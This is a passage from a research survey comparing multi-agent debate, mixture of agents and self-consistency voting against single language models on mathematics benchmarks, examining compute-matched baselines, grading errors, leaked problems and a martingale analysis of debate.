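# Testing whether multi-agent language-model systems beat single models on mathematics: compute budgets, answer grading and leaked problems

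## What is compared, and how a gain can be false

A large language model can work on a mathematics problem alone, or several copies can work together as a multi-agent system, reading and correcting one another's solutions. Many papers report that multi-agent systems score higher than a single model on mathematics benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo 100 grade-school word problems. One copy working alone solved 77% of them, while three copies that read one another's solutions and revised their own solved 85%.

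Later work makes the claim on harder problems. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition problems. The model solved 56.8% of them in a single attempt. Three copies solved 89.2% when they discussed each answer, submitted it only if all agreed, and could retry after a grader rejected it.

Both papers also report a score between those of the single model and the multi-agent system. When Du and colleagues let several copies answer separately and took the majority answer, the score was 81%. When Yang and colleagues let one model retry alone after a rejection, it reached 78.8%. So half of the first gain, and about two thirds of the second, could be achieved without teamwork. Whether the rest comes from teamwork depends on what else differed between the systems being compared.

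### Agents and four ways of using them

Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as an autonomous system with reasoning, planning, memory and tools in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a review of 141 studies. In most mathematics experiments, an agent is just a model call with a role, such as solver or reviewer, and a context, which is the text the model reads. Two agents are often the same model with different instructions. In 81.5% of the debate designs that Motger and colleagues catalogued, all the agents shared one model.

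In this report, a system is multi-agent if at least one model call reads what another agent wrote. Independent attempts, however many there are, count as a single-model baseline. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a shared codebase for more than 20 multi-agent methods, instead classifies voting over independent answers as a multi-agent method.

The following problem from Du and colleagues illustrates the procedures. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are there in total? There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the answer is 595.

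The simplest procedure is a greedy pass, in which the model makes one attempt at each problem. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it has a probability for every possible next token. In a greedy pass it always takes the most probable one. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) scored their baseline models this way in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, with one solution per problem at temperature zero. Temperature controls how freely a model departs from its most probable token. If the greedy solution to the chest problem wrongly subtracts 35 from the number of emeralds and ends on 560, then 560 is graded, because the model makes no other attempt.

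Self-consistency voting gives the model more chances. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompt the model to reason step by step, sample several solutions at a temperature above zero so that they differ, and then ignore the reasoning and take the most common final answer. For m samples with final answers a₁, …, aₘ, the chosen answer is

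arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

that is, the a on which the most samples ended. Five samples of the chest problem might end on 595, 225, 595, 560 and 595, and 595 wins with three votes. The bet is that correct solutions, by whatever route, arrive at the same place while mistakes scatter. It paid off handsomely for PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time: on grade-school problems a greedy pass scored 56.5% and a vote over 40 samples 74.4%. No sample had read another.

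In a debate, each agent first solves the problem alone, then receives the other agents' solutions and is asked to use them as additional information and answer again. This can repeat for several rounds. Du and colleagues print a debate between two agents on the chest problem. In the first round, one agent guesses the number of rubies and gets 225, while the other gets 595. In the second, the first agent corrects the number of rubies to 140 but subtracts 35 from the emeralds and gets 560, while the other keeps 595. In the third, both answer 595. A vote over the two first-round answers would have tied. The debate broke the tie, but a third independent sample might have done so too.

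Motger and colleagues found that debate research has settled on one pattern, in which every agent reads everything the other agents write and a vote decides at the end. This happened more by convention than by comparing designs. The usual debate is self-consistency voting in which the agents also read each other's answers. A separate judge has a part in the decision in 38.4% of the designs. The review does not count one agent reflecting on its own work, or one-way feedback, as debate.

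Mixture of agents also works with independent answers, but a model call takes the place of the vote. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), Wang, Wang and colleagues have several "proposers" each write a response and an "aggregator" read them all and write a new one. They warn the aggregator in its prompt that some responses may be wrong and tell it not to simply copy them. The scheme can have several layers. Each model after the first layer then reads all the outputs of the previous layer, and a single model writes the final answer. Suppose three proposers put the chest at 225, 560 and 595. A vote would be tied, but an aggregator can check the emerald step and write 595. As *VeriMoA* (2025) points out, text in this scheme passes only forward, whereas debaters reply to one another.

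The proposers may be different models or one model sampled several times. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests instruction following rather than mathematics, Wang, Wang and colleagues got a win rate of 61.3% with six different proposers and 56.7% with six samples from one model. A mixed team adds other models' abilities as well as the exchange, so comparing it with a single model measures both effects together.

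Voting can only return an answer that appears in one of the samples, while debaters and aggregators can write a new one. Du and colleagues found problems where every agent started with a wrong answer but the debate ended with the right one. They also found debates in which all the agents settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. Experiments therefore need to measure whether exchange between agents corrects answers more often than it spoils them.

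### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from a handful of problem sets. Cobbe and colleagues had people write the word problems in GSM8K, and Du and colleagues took their 100 problems from that set. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected the MATH problems from American high-school competitions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used 4,500 of the MATH test problems for training and kept the other 500, now called MATH-500, for testing. AIME and HMMT are student contests with new problems every year, and in *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) run models on them soon after they take place. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) collected olympiad problems for *Omni-MATH* because models were already solving the older sets.

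| Benchmark | Test problems | Final answer | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | a number | grade school, two to eight steps |
| MATH | 5,000 | a number or expression in a box | high-school contests, levels 1 to 5 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | as in MATH | as in MATH |
| AIME | 30 a year | a whole number from 0 to 999 | qualifier for the US olympiad |
| HMMT (February) | 30 a year | a number or expression | university-run contest for strong students |
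| Omni-MATH | 4,428 | many forms | olympiad, difficulty rated up to 10 |

Yang and colleagues used a cleaned version of the last set, Omni-MATH 2, which sorts problems into ten tiers of difficulty.

A team's possible gain on any of these benchmarks is limited by headroom, the share of problems the baseline still gets wrong. If a model scores 96% alone, a team can add at most four points. GSM8K, MATH and MATH-500 leave almost no headroom for the strongest models of late 2026. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps* (2026) used GSM8K only in preliminary runs, because the models it tested already scored so high that a method could add at most a point or two. The highest achievable GSM8K score may be slightly below 100%, since Cobbe and colleagues estimated that up to 2% of its problems contain breaking errors. OpenAI's o1 was almost perfect on MATH by December 2024, according to *Benchmarking at the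 Edge of Comprehension* (2026). Developers have largely stopped reporting such scores, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found none on MATH-500 for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.

AIME also leaves little room for improvement. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a top score of 96.4% on the 2026 contest. The best model that Balunovic and colleagues tested had already scored 92.5% on the 2025 HMMT problems. GPT-5 scored 78% on the harder half of that contest, but Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that it had solved 14 of the 15 problems at least once in four attempts. Its errors were due more to unreliability than to inability, and voting can often correct unreliability without any exchange between agents. Models have improved a good deal since then. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), mathematicians put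 together 100 research-level questions, and only one remained unsolved by September 2026. HMMT probably has little room left for improvement either.

Omni-MATH leaves more room for improvement. In May 2026, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* reported that no frontier model scored above 91% on it. The older sets can still show differences between methods when the models are weaker. Huang and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, working alone, scored 72.8% on MATH.

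### From prompt to score

Getting from a problem to a reported percentage takes six steps: generate, exchange, select, extract, compare and average. In the two-agent debate on the chest problem, each agent first generates a solution to a prompt that, in the version of Du and colleagues, asks for an explanation and then a single number inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around the answer. The agents then exchange solutions, twice in this example. By the end they have written six solutions, whereas a greedy pass writes one, and for four of the six the model also had to read earlier solutions.

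Compute becomes unequal at these first two steps. A multi-agent system may beat a single greedy pass only because it made more attempts or generated more reasoning text.

The system then selects an answer by a vote over the last answers, by a judge or by an aggregator. A program extracts the contents of the box, 595, and compares them with the reference answer. This is easy for whole numbers, but for other answers the program has to recognise that, for example, 0.5 and 1/2 are the same. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote formatting rules for such cases, while Balunovic and colleagues convert each answer into a symbolic expression and test it for equality with algebra software. Gao and colleagues found the answers to olympiad problems too varied for fixed rules, so they used a language model as the grader.

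Grading errors can also produce a false gain. A grader may reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). For example, an agent that writes a correct 595 but forgets to box it may get no credit. If teams and single models lose credit this way equally often, the difference between their scores stays roughly the same. But a team's last agent may follow the format better or worse than a single model does, which creates a gap unrelated to mathematical ability. Misread answers can also affect voting, before the final answer is graded, because a program must extract and compare the sampled answers to count votes. When the correct answer is 0.5, a program that treats 1/2 as a different answer splits the correct votes.

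Finally, each problem is marked right or wrong, and the score is the percentage right. Balunovic and colleagues run every model four times on each problem and average the results, because in a single run of a 30-problem contest, one answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points, which could be mistaken for a gain.

If the chest problem and its answer leaked into the model's training data, the model may recall 595 instead of working it out. The team and the baseline normally use the same model, so a leak need not favour the team. It might raise both scores equally, or raise the baseline so high that exchange cannot improve on it. In either case, the gap between their scores no longer measures the effect of exchange on problems the model has to solve.

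With these errors in view, the question can be put precisely: does exchange between agents add accuracy beyond what the same model gains from the same resources without exchange? The gain that papers usually report splits into two parts:

team − greedy pass = (baseline at the team's budget − greedy pass) + (team − baseline at the team's budget).

When debate beats a single answer, the gain from a single answer to a vote among several comes from extra compute, and only the further gain from voting to debate comes from the exchange between models. In the figures of Du and colleagues, accuracy rises eight points, from 77 to 85, with four points from voting and four from debate, provided that the vote had the same budget as the debate.

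That condition must specify which resource is equal. If both sides write the same number of answers, the debaters still process more total tokens, because they read each other's work. A limit on thinking tokens, the intermediate reasoning a model generates, does not count that reading. The lone model that Yang and colleagues allowed to retry also received feedback from a grader that its answer was wrong, which a plain vote does not use. A team could well win under one of these budgets and lose under another.

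## Debate against voting with the same number of answers

Du and colleagues compared debate with voting on GSM8K, using three agents for each method. Each voter answered once, while each debater also revised its answer at least once, so voting produced three answers and debate produced at least six. Debate's four-point lead could therefore be due to the extra answers, or to chance, since the test had only 100 problems.

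Huang, Chen and colleagues (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, 2023) repeated the experiment with the same number of answers for voting as for debate. They kept the original prompts, used a March 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and ran three agents through two rounds of revision on all 1,319 test problems.

| Answers written per problem | Voting | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% (a single answer) | |
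| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round of revision) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

Debate scores slightly higher than a vote of three but 5.2 points lower than a vote of nine, a difference of about 69 problems. In the earlier formula, debate's 6.3-point gain over a single answer is the 11.5 points added by the extra answers minus the 5.2 points lost through the exchange.

The second round of debate did not improve accuracy, while adding three more independent answers to the vote raised it by almost three points. One likely reason is that the final vote in a debate counts only the last three answers, all written by agents that had read the same material. The six earlier answers affect the result only if they changed those three. Huang and colleagues regard debate as another way to find the answer on which several attempts agree, with the model doing the counting.

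These scores from an early-2023 model are now history, but the experiment established the control that later studies of debate have to pass.

### Prompts and settings

Two methods can produce the same number of answers even though one has a better prompt or better settings. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) summarises two 2024 papers on this problem. *Should We Be Going MAD?* (Smit and colleagues) found that debate did no better than advanced single-agent methods and that its results were sensitive to its settings. *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* (Wang and colleagues) found that a single agent with a good prompt could sometimes beat a discussion among several agents.

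Debate is sensitive to its settings, so comparing it with voting can mislead in either direction. Debate may lose to a vote it could have beaten with better settings, or it may win because its developers tuned it over many settings while nobody tuned the vote.

Huang and colleagues describe an example of the prompt problem from a writing task. A model had to write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given words, and an earlier study reported that reviewing its own draft raised its coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. However, the requirement to use every word was clear only in the feedback, not in the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, a single attempt covered 81.8% of the words, and self-review lowered coverage to 75.1%. Debate prompts can have the same flaw if the request to revise contains advice that the single model never gets.

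Bad settings can also handicap the vote. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, gave a greedy pass, a vote of three and a two-agent debate the same ceiling of 960 generated tokens on each of 150 GSM8K problems. With Ministral 3 8B, debate scored 79.3% and voting 74.7%, but the greedy pass scored 90.7%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 had led this model to produce nonsensical arithmetic and omit answers, so the vote was a broken baseline. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote scored 83.3% and the debate 60.7%, but the debate was handicapped because each agent had only 192 tokens for its first solution, while each voter had 320. A comparison between debate and voting should therefore always include the single greedy answer, to reveal a faulty vote.

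### Voting before and after the debate

Choi and colleagues separated the effect of debating from the effect of voting by comparing a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after they had debated. Each team had five copies of one model, either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from Alibaba or Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta. The debates ran for two, three or five rounds. In decentralised debates, every agent read all the others' answers. In sparse debates, each agent read only some of them, and in centralised debates, one agent gathered the answers and wrote the update. Two of the seven benchmarks tested mathematics, one with simple arithmetic and the other with GSM8K. The other five covered medicine, formal logic, everyday reasoning (two sets) and human preferences between responses.

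| | Qwen, arithmetic | Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent (average of five runs) | 81.4% | 87.1% | 73.2% | 73.9% |
| Vote on five first answers | 99.0% | 94.0% | 89.0% | 87.3% |
| Decentralised debate, two rounds | 76.0% | 88.7% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Decentralised debate, five rounds | 67.0% | 83.3% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Sparse debate, two rounds | 84.0% | 90.3% | 85.0% | 81.3% |
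| Centralised debate, two rounds | 43.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 64.0% |

On both mathematics benchmarks and with both models, the simple vote beat all nine versions of debate, even though it used fewer answers. Five agents in a decentralised debate write 15 answers by the end of the second round and 30 by the end of the fifth, while the vote used only the first five answers.

The results were less one-sided outside mathematics. With Qwen, at least one of the nine versions of debate beat the vote on each of the other five benchmarks, usually by one to three points. With Llama, this happened on two of the five. But this comparison favors debate because it picks the best version after seeing the scores. Over all seven benchmarks, the vote had the highest average with both models.

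Choi and colleagues also tried a larger model and more varied agents. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate 94.0%. The single agent scored 75.7%, 11 points below the much smaller Qwen model. A larger model of the same family is unlikely to be that much worse at grade-school problems, so a prompt or formatting fault seems more likely. If so, most of the apparent 19-point gain over one agent does not come from better reasoning. When the five agents had different roles, such as mathematician, lawyer and programmer, the vote scored 93.7% and the best debate 89.0%.

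### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They model an agent's belief as a set of positive weights α₁, …, α_K, one for each of K possible answers, where answer 1 is correct. To answer a question, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random probabilities that sum to one, with these weights. It then draws its answer from those probabilities. Averaged over both draws, the chance of a correct answer is

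p = α₁ / S, where S = α₁ + … + α_K.

Voting does well in this model because it magnifies small advantages. Let Δ be the gap between the chance of the correct answer and that of the most likely wrong one. For N agents with the same weights, Choi and colleagues prove that if N > K/Δ², the vote is correct with probability at least

1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

The bound approaches certainty as N grows, provided the correct answer is the most likely one, even if its initial probability is well below 50%. It is of little use for small teams. With three possible answers at probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, it applies only to teams of more than 75 agents. Choi and colleagues derive a sharper result for teams of any size in an appendix.

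Debate enters the model as counting. An agent reads n answers from the previous round, its own among them, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time it appears. If c of the n answers are correct, the agent's new chance of being right is

p′ = (α₁ + c) / (S + n).

Now suppose that the answers it reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. Then the expected value of c is np. Since α₁ = Sp, the expected value of p′ is

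(Sp + np) / (S + n) = p.

The chance can rise or fall in any one debate, but its expected value does not change. A quantity with this property is called a martingale.

In the chest problem from earlier, suppose each of five agents starts with a weight of 3 on the correct answer, 595, and 2 on the wrong answer, 560, so each has a 60% chance of being right. If all five first answer 595, the weights become 8 and 2, and the chance rises to 80%. If all five first answer 560, the weights become 3 and 7, and the chance falls to 30%. Averaged over all combinations of first answers, the chance is still 60%.

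This result concerns the average agent, but a team's score depends on its vote. Debate does not improve the vote either. In the same example, a vote on the five first answers is right 68.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% after one round of debate. Voting works best when mistakes are independent. Debate makes them less independent because all the agents learn from the same five answers, so an unlucky first round misleads all of them at once.

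Estornell and Liu reach a related conclusion from a different theory. When the models or their responses are similar, debate can converge to the majority opinion. If the majority shares a misconception, more discussion will not correct it.

### Where the argument can fail

The proof's weakest assumption is that agents count answers without checking them. In the model, a sound derivation of 595 and a faulty derivation of 560 each add exactly 1 to a weight. Advocates of debate in mathematics usually hope that agents will find the sound derivation more convincing, because checking a solution can be easier than finding it. The assumption excludes that possibility, so the proof shows only that debate does not help agents that cannot tell good reasoning from bad. Whether real models can tell the difference has to be tested by experiment.

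Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost*, leave the question open in their own model. If C is everything an agent reads during the debate, Bayes' rule gives

log [P(right | C) / P(wrong | C)] = log [P(right) / P(wrong)] + log [P(C | right) / P(C | wrong)].

The last term can be positive or negative. Debate helps when the agent reads good evidence and uses it well, but it hurts when the text misleads the agent, and these two effects need not cancel.

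Another assumption is that an agent's teammates are, on average, as reliable as the agent itself. This holds for identical models that all read one another. In a mixed team, a weak model can gain by reading a strong one, but the strong one may lose by reading the weak one. Choi and colleagues extend the theory to such teams, still relying on counting. They use a measure of the whole group's belief, which again stays constant on average.

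The model also barely accounts for debaters writing new answers, because under its rules reading can only add weight to an answer already given.

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of the five agents before voting, which stayed roughly flat from round to round. Their arithmetic scores fit the prediction less well. With Qwen, the vote's accuracy fell from 99% before the debate to 67% after five rounds. If a vote among five agents is right 67% of the time, their average accuracy can be at most about 80%, and only if all five are right whenever the vote is right and two are right whenever it is wrong. A single agent scored 81%, so debate probably made the individual agents worse at arithmetic.

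Qiao and colleagues found a case that departs from the prediction in the opposite direction. They also removed the final vote and followed individual agents, using two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH problems. Accuracy rose quickly over the first rounds and then levelled off. Other pairs of models did worse when their answers became less stable during the debate. The experiment shows that an agent can improve while debating, but it does not compare the result with a vote of equal budget or show how much the agents would have improved by simply trying again.

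The effect of revising an answer can be tested separately from the effect of reading other agents' reasoning. When Huang and colleagues asked a single gpt-3.5-turbo to review its own GSM8K answers, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two reviews. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared self-revision with debate. Ten copies of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered problems and revised their answers twice. In one condition they read their peers' reasoning, in another they saw only their own previous answer, and in a third they read reasoning about unrelated problems. The mathematics problems came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger, less common ones.

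Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as solitary revision and was no more accurate. The agents often adopted the team's most common answer, doing so 85.5% of the time in the most extreme case. In another case, the team had produced a correct answer but voted for a wrong one on almost a third of the problems. However, the agents had little to check, because the experiment cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens. Good arguments might have persuaded more agents if the extracts had been longer.

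Newer models may have the opposite problem and rarely change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), committees of two or three models, including several versions of GPT-5.6, discussed 50 opinion questions. The models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones, yet 92% to 97% of their final choices matched their initial ones. This shows that a transcript full of agreement or disagreement is poor evidence that a model changed its position. The study controls for model family and tone, but it cannot show whether debate improves mathematics because it has no voting baseline and its questions have no correct answers.

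Choi and colleagues also tested what would happen if agents could recognise a correct answer, by letting any agent that reached one keep it for the rest of the debate. On GSM8K with Qwen, this raised the score after five rounds from 83.3% to 96.7%, above the 94.0% from a simple vote taken at the start. This method is not usable in practice because it requires the answer key. Two usable substitutes relied on the previous round's majority answer instead. Agents either kept an answer that matched it or switched to it 30% of the time. Both raised the debate's score to 91.3%, still below the simple vote.

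### Nine votes against three rounds of debate

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng ran the largest of these comparisons in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (September 2026). They tested 23 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters, and chose small models because these had room to improve. Three agents each answered, then twice read one another's answers and revised their own, for nine answers in all. The control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model, with the same spread of temperatures. All methods used the same 100 problems per task.

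| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine | Generated tokens, debate ÷ vote | Total tokens, debate ÷ vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 1.18 | 2.34 |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 0.84 | 3.36 |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 0.93 | 3.51 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 1.10 | 3.80 |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA (p < 0.002 for each), but not on arithmetic, where most models were already close to 100%. Compared with a vote among nine answers, debate showed no statistically significant difference on arithmetic, GSM8K or MMLU, and scored 2.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA (p = 0.011).

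Across all the tasks, including a fifth on writing biographies, debate generated 1.06 times as many tokens as voting. Counting the tokens read as well, it used 3.4 times as many. The difference in price is smaller, because reading a token usually costs less than writing one. Even so, the comparison favored debate, which only tied, since voting could have drawn more samples for the same price.

The difference between debate and voting varies widely across models, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 55% with debate and 40% with voting, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 78% with debate and 85% with voting. A paper that tested only one of these models could have reported a large win for debate or for voting, depending on which model it used.

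The transcripts also show that debate does more than change answers at random. Answers changed from wrong to right almost twice as often as from right to wrong (7.6% against 4.0% of cases). This is hard to reconcile with a strict martingale, in which the two should balance. But an agent that moves towards the majority will often improve, and a vote would have returned the majority's answer anyway. Debate can therefore make each agent more accurate without making the team more accurate than a vote.

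In a separate test with teams of different models, most of the benefit came from the first exchange, which raised the average score over the four tasks from 84.6% to 87.2%. The average then stayed about level, although the GSM8K score kept rising slowly, from 93.2% after the first exchange to 94.5% after the fourth. Each extra round also added answers, so these gains were not measured at an equal budget.

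Ferreira and colleagues found two technical faults that could have decided the comparison by themselves. Debate transcripts grow with every round, and for five models that reason at length they exceeded the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The agents then returned empty answers, which the grader marked wrong. In the comparison with equal temperatures, debate first appeared to lose by 1.84 points. Repeating the affected runs with a larger window reduced the gap to 0.06 points.

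The other fault favoured debate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, debate seemed to beat voting by 3.2 points. A limit of 4,096 thinking tokens had cut off some models mid-reasoning, which hurt voting more because later debaters could start from what their peers had written. With the full limit restored, voting led by 0.6 points, again within the noise. Giving both methods the same number of answers is therefore not enough for a fair comparison if one method's answers are more likely to be cut short.

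### A debate that beat voting at similar cost

In *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for debate among these studies. They accept that earlier debates often lost to voting with the same compute, and they add a small network that chooses which previous answers each agent sees before each revision. The agents are three different models, the non-reasoning version of Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano and Mistral-small-3.2. The network learns from problems with known answers, earning a reward when its choice turns a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty when the reverse happens.

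The martingale depends on the assumption that agents read a neutral sample of answers. If the network can select better-than-average answers, that assumption no longer holds, and the agents' accuracy should rise.

Ye and colleagues compared debate with a strong voting baseline. Three agents debating for three rounds write nine answers, but they also use compute to read. The vote was therefore given extra answers until it used about as much compute as the full debate, under a measure that accounts for differences between the models. Ye and colleagues also reported the best score the vote reached along the way, which favours voting. The results below are for the hardest level of MATH.

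| Method | Accuracy | Cost (full debate = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok alone | 48.5% | 11% |
| Vote, one answer from each model | 55.0% | 27% |
| Vote, 12 answers from the three models | 64.0% | 108% |
| Full debate, everyone reads everything | 65.7% | 100% |
| Debate with selective reading | 68.2% | 99% |

Selective debate also beat the best vote on GPQA Diamond, 68.7% to 63.3%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the two were practically tied, with 66.3% for debate and 66.2% for the vote.

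This is a real but narrow win under a sensible budget. Each test set had 100 problems, so the lead on MATH is about four problems. The authors repeated the runs, which reduces the noise from sampling but not from the choice of problems. The network also trained on 150 MATH problems with their answers, while the vote used no training data. A fairer comparison would use the same 150 problems to learn how much weight to give each model's votes. Ferreira and colleagues tried a simple form of this with their own mixed teams, weighting each vote by the model's accuracy, and the vote's lead over debate widened from 1.0 to 1.4 points.

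It is also unclear how much selective reading contributes on MATH. The network kept about 15 of the 18 possible links between answers, so the agents still read most of one another's answers. In another arrangement, where each round used three copies of a single model (first Mistral, then GPT, then Grok), the full debate scored 69.5% and the selective one 67.2%. This suggests the benefit came largely from letting different models build on one another's work.

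Even that benefit depended on the models. After the provider retired Grok-4.1, Ye and colleagues repeated the MATH experiment with Grok-4.3. The full debate now scored 62.2% and the vote 62.5%, while selective debate stayed ahead at 65.2%. Ferreira and colleagues also found that the result depended on the models. Across 80 teams of three different small models, debate scored one point lower on average than a vote with the same number of answers, but 0.4 points higher when all three models were strong. The paper's claim that it "ends the debate on whether MAD is valuable" (MAD stands for multi-agent debate) goes well beyond this evidence.

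The answers in the experiment were also very short for such hard problems. On the validation set, three quarters of Grok's answers had at most 157 tokens, and three quarters of Mistral's had at most 432. A voter had one brief attempt at each problem, while a debater could return to it twice and continue from what others had written. Part of debate's advantage may come from reasoning for longer, which a single model could also have done by spending the same budget on one long solution.

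## Two equal-budget experiments with opposite results

Giving both sides the same number of answers equalises compute only roughly. Two studies from 2026, neither of which used a mathematics benchmark, measured the budget more finely and reached opposite conclusions. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave a single model and several kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens, and the single model usually did at least as well. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared methods by estimated computing time, and the teams did better.

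### The same number of thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela tested two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four can reason at length before they answer. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of multi-hop questions, which take a chain of facts to answer. A four-hop question might ask for the birth country of the founder of the university that a certain novelist's wife attended. From MuSiQue, Tran and Kiela kept only the 1,175 four-hop questions. The prompts included no documents, so the models had to recall each fact.

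These are not mathematics problems, but part of the result may carry over to mathematics. In both kinds of task, later steps depend on earlier ones, so losing an intermediate result between agents can ruin the answer. The part that depends on checking is less likely to carry over, because an agent can confirm that 175 minus 35 is 140 by redoing the subtraction, but it cannot work out by reasoning where someone was born. Teams may therefore have more to gain in mathematics than they had here.

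The single agent received the whole budget in one call. The teams divided it among their members, in five designs:

- Sequential: a planner splits the question into ordered steps, a worker handles each step and passes on its result, and an aggregator gives the final answer.
- Subtasks: a planner splits the question into independent parts, and workers handle them in parallel.
- Roles: a solver, a fact extractor, a sceptic and a second solver all work on the full question, and an aggregator combines what they write.
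- Debate: two agents answer, each criticises and improves the other's answer, and a judge picks one.
- Ensemble: several agents answer independently, and a judge picks the best answer.

The ensemble resembles self-consistency voting, but with a judge instead of a vote. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models and both question sets.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
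|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, four of the five teams beat the single agent, and debate leads by eight points. From 500 tokens up, the single agent has the highest average. Its lead over roles, debate and the ensemble shrinks to less than a point at 10,000 tokens, while its lead over the sequential team stays at about four points. Tran and Kiela treat the sequential team as their main comparison because it also works through the question step by step and differs from the single agent mainly in passing messages.

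The limit is a maximum, and the single agent rarely came near the higher limits. On MuSiQue with a limit of 10,000, Qwen working alone used 1,462 tokens on average, while its debates used 4,465 and its ensembles 6,230. The single agent looks better when the comparison is based on tokens actually used. It scored 27.1% with those 1,462 tokens, whereas debate with a limit of 2,000 used 1,968 tokens and scored 23.4%.

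Tran and Kiela count systems as tied when their 95% confidence intervals overlap, but the intervals they report look too narrow. Qwen scored 26.0% on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens, with a reported interval of 26.0% to 27.1%, but chance variation in a sample of 1,175 questions is about 2.5 points either way. A few scores lie outside their reported intervals.

Their question-by-question counts are firmer evidence. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 MuSiQue questions that the sequential team got wrong, and the reverse happened on 72. With Qwen, the counts were 96 and 60. If the two systems were equally good, splits this uneven would be rare (p < 0.001 for Gemini and about 0.005 for Qwen).

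The team seems to lose some questions by dropping correct answers. In 23 of those 124 Gemini questions, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The same happened to the single agent in 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

The debaters also shared unusually little information. The prompts tell each debater to output only a final answer, so the critic sees the opponent's answer without the reasoning behind it. Under these rules, two agents working on the chest problem would exchange only the numbers 560 and 595. The debaters in Du and colleagues' study, by contrast, read whole solutions.

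Two further checks support the comparison with the sequential team. The single agent stayed ahead when Tran and Kiela had a model thoroughly reword the MuSiQue questions. They also removed the limit and tested five Gemini versions, up to a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The single agent led with all five, but by only 0.2 or 0.3 points with four of them.

### The data processing argument

Tran and Kiela also argue from information theory that a single agent should have the advantage. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, including its reasoning so far, and M the messages that team members pass on. The argument has four steps.

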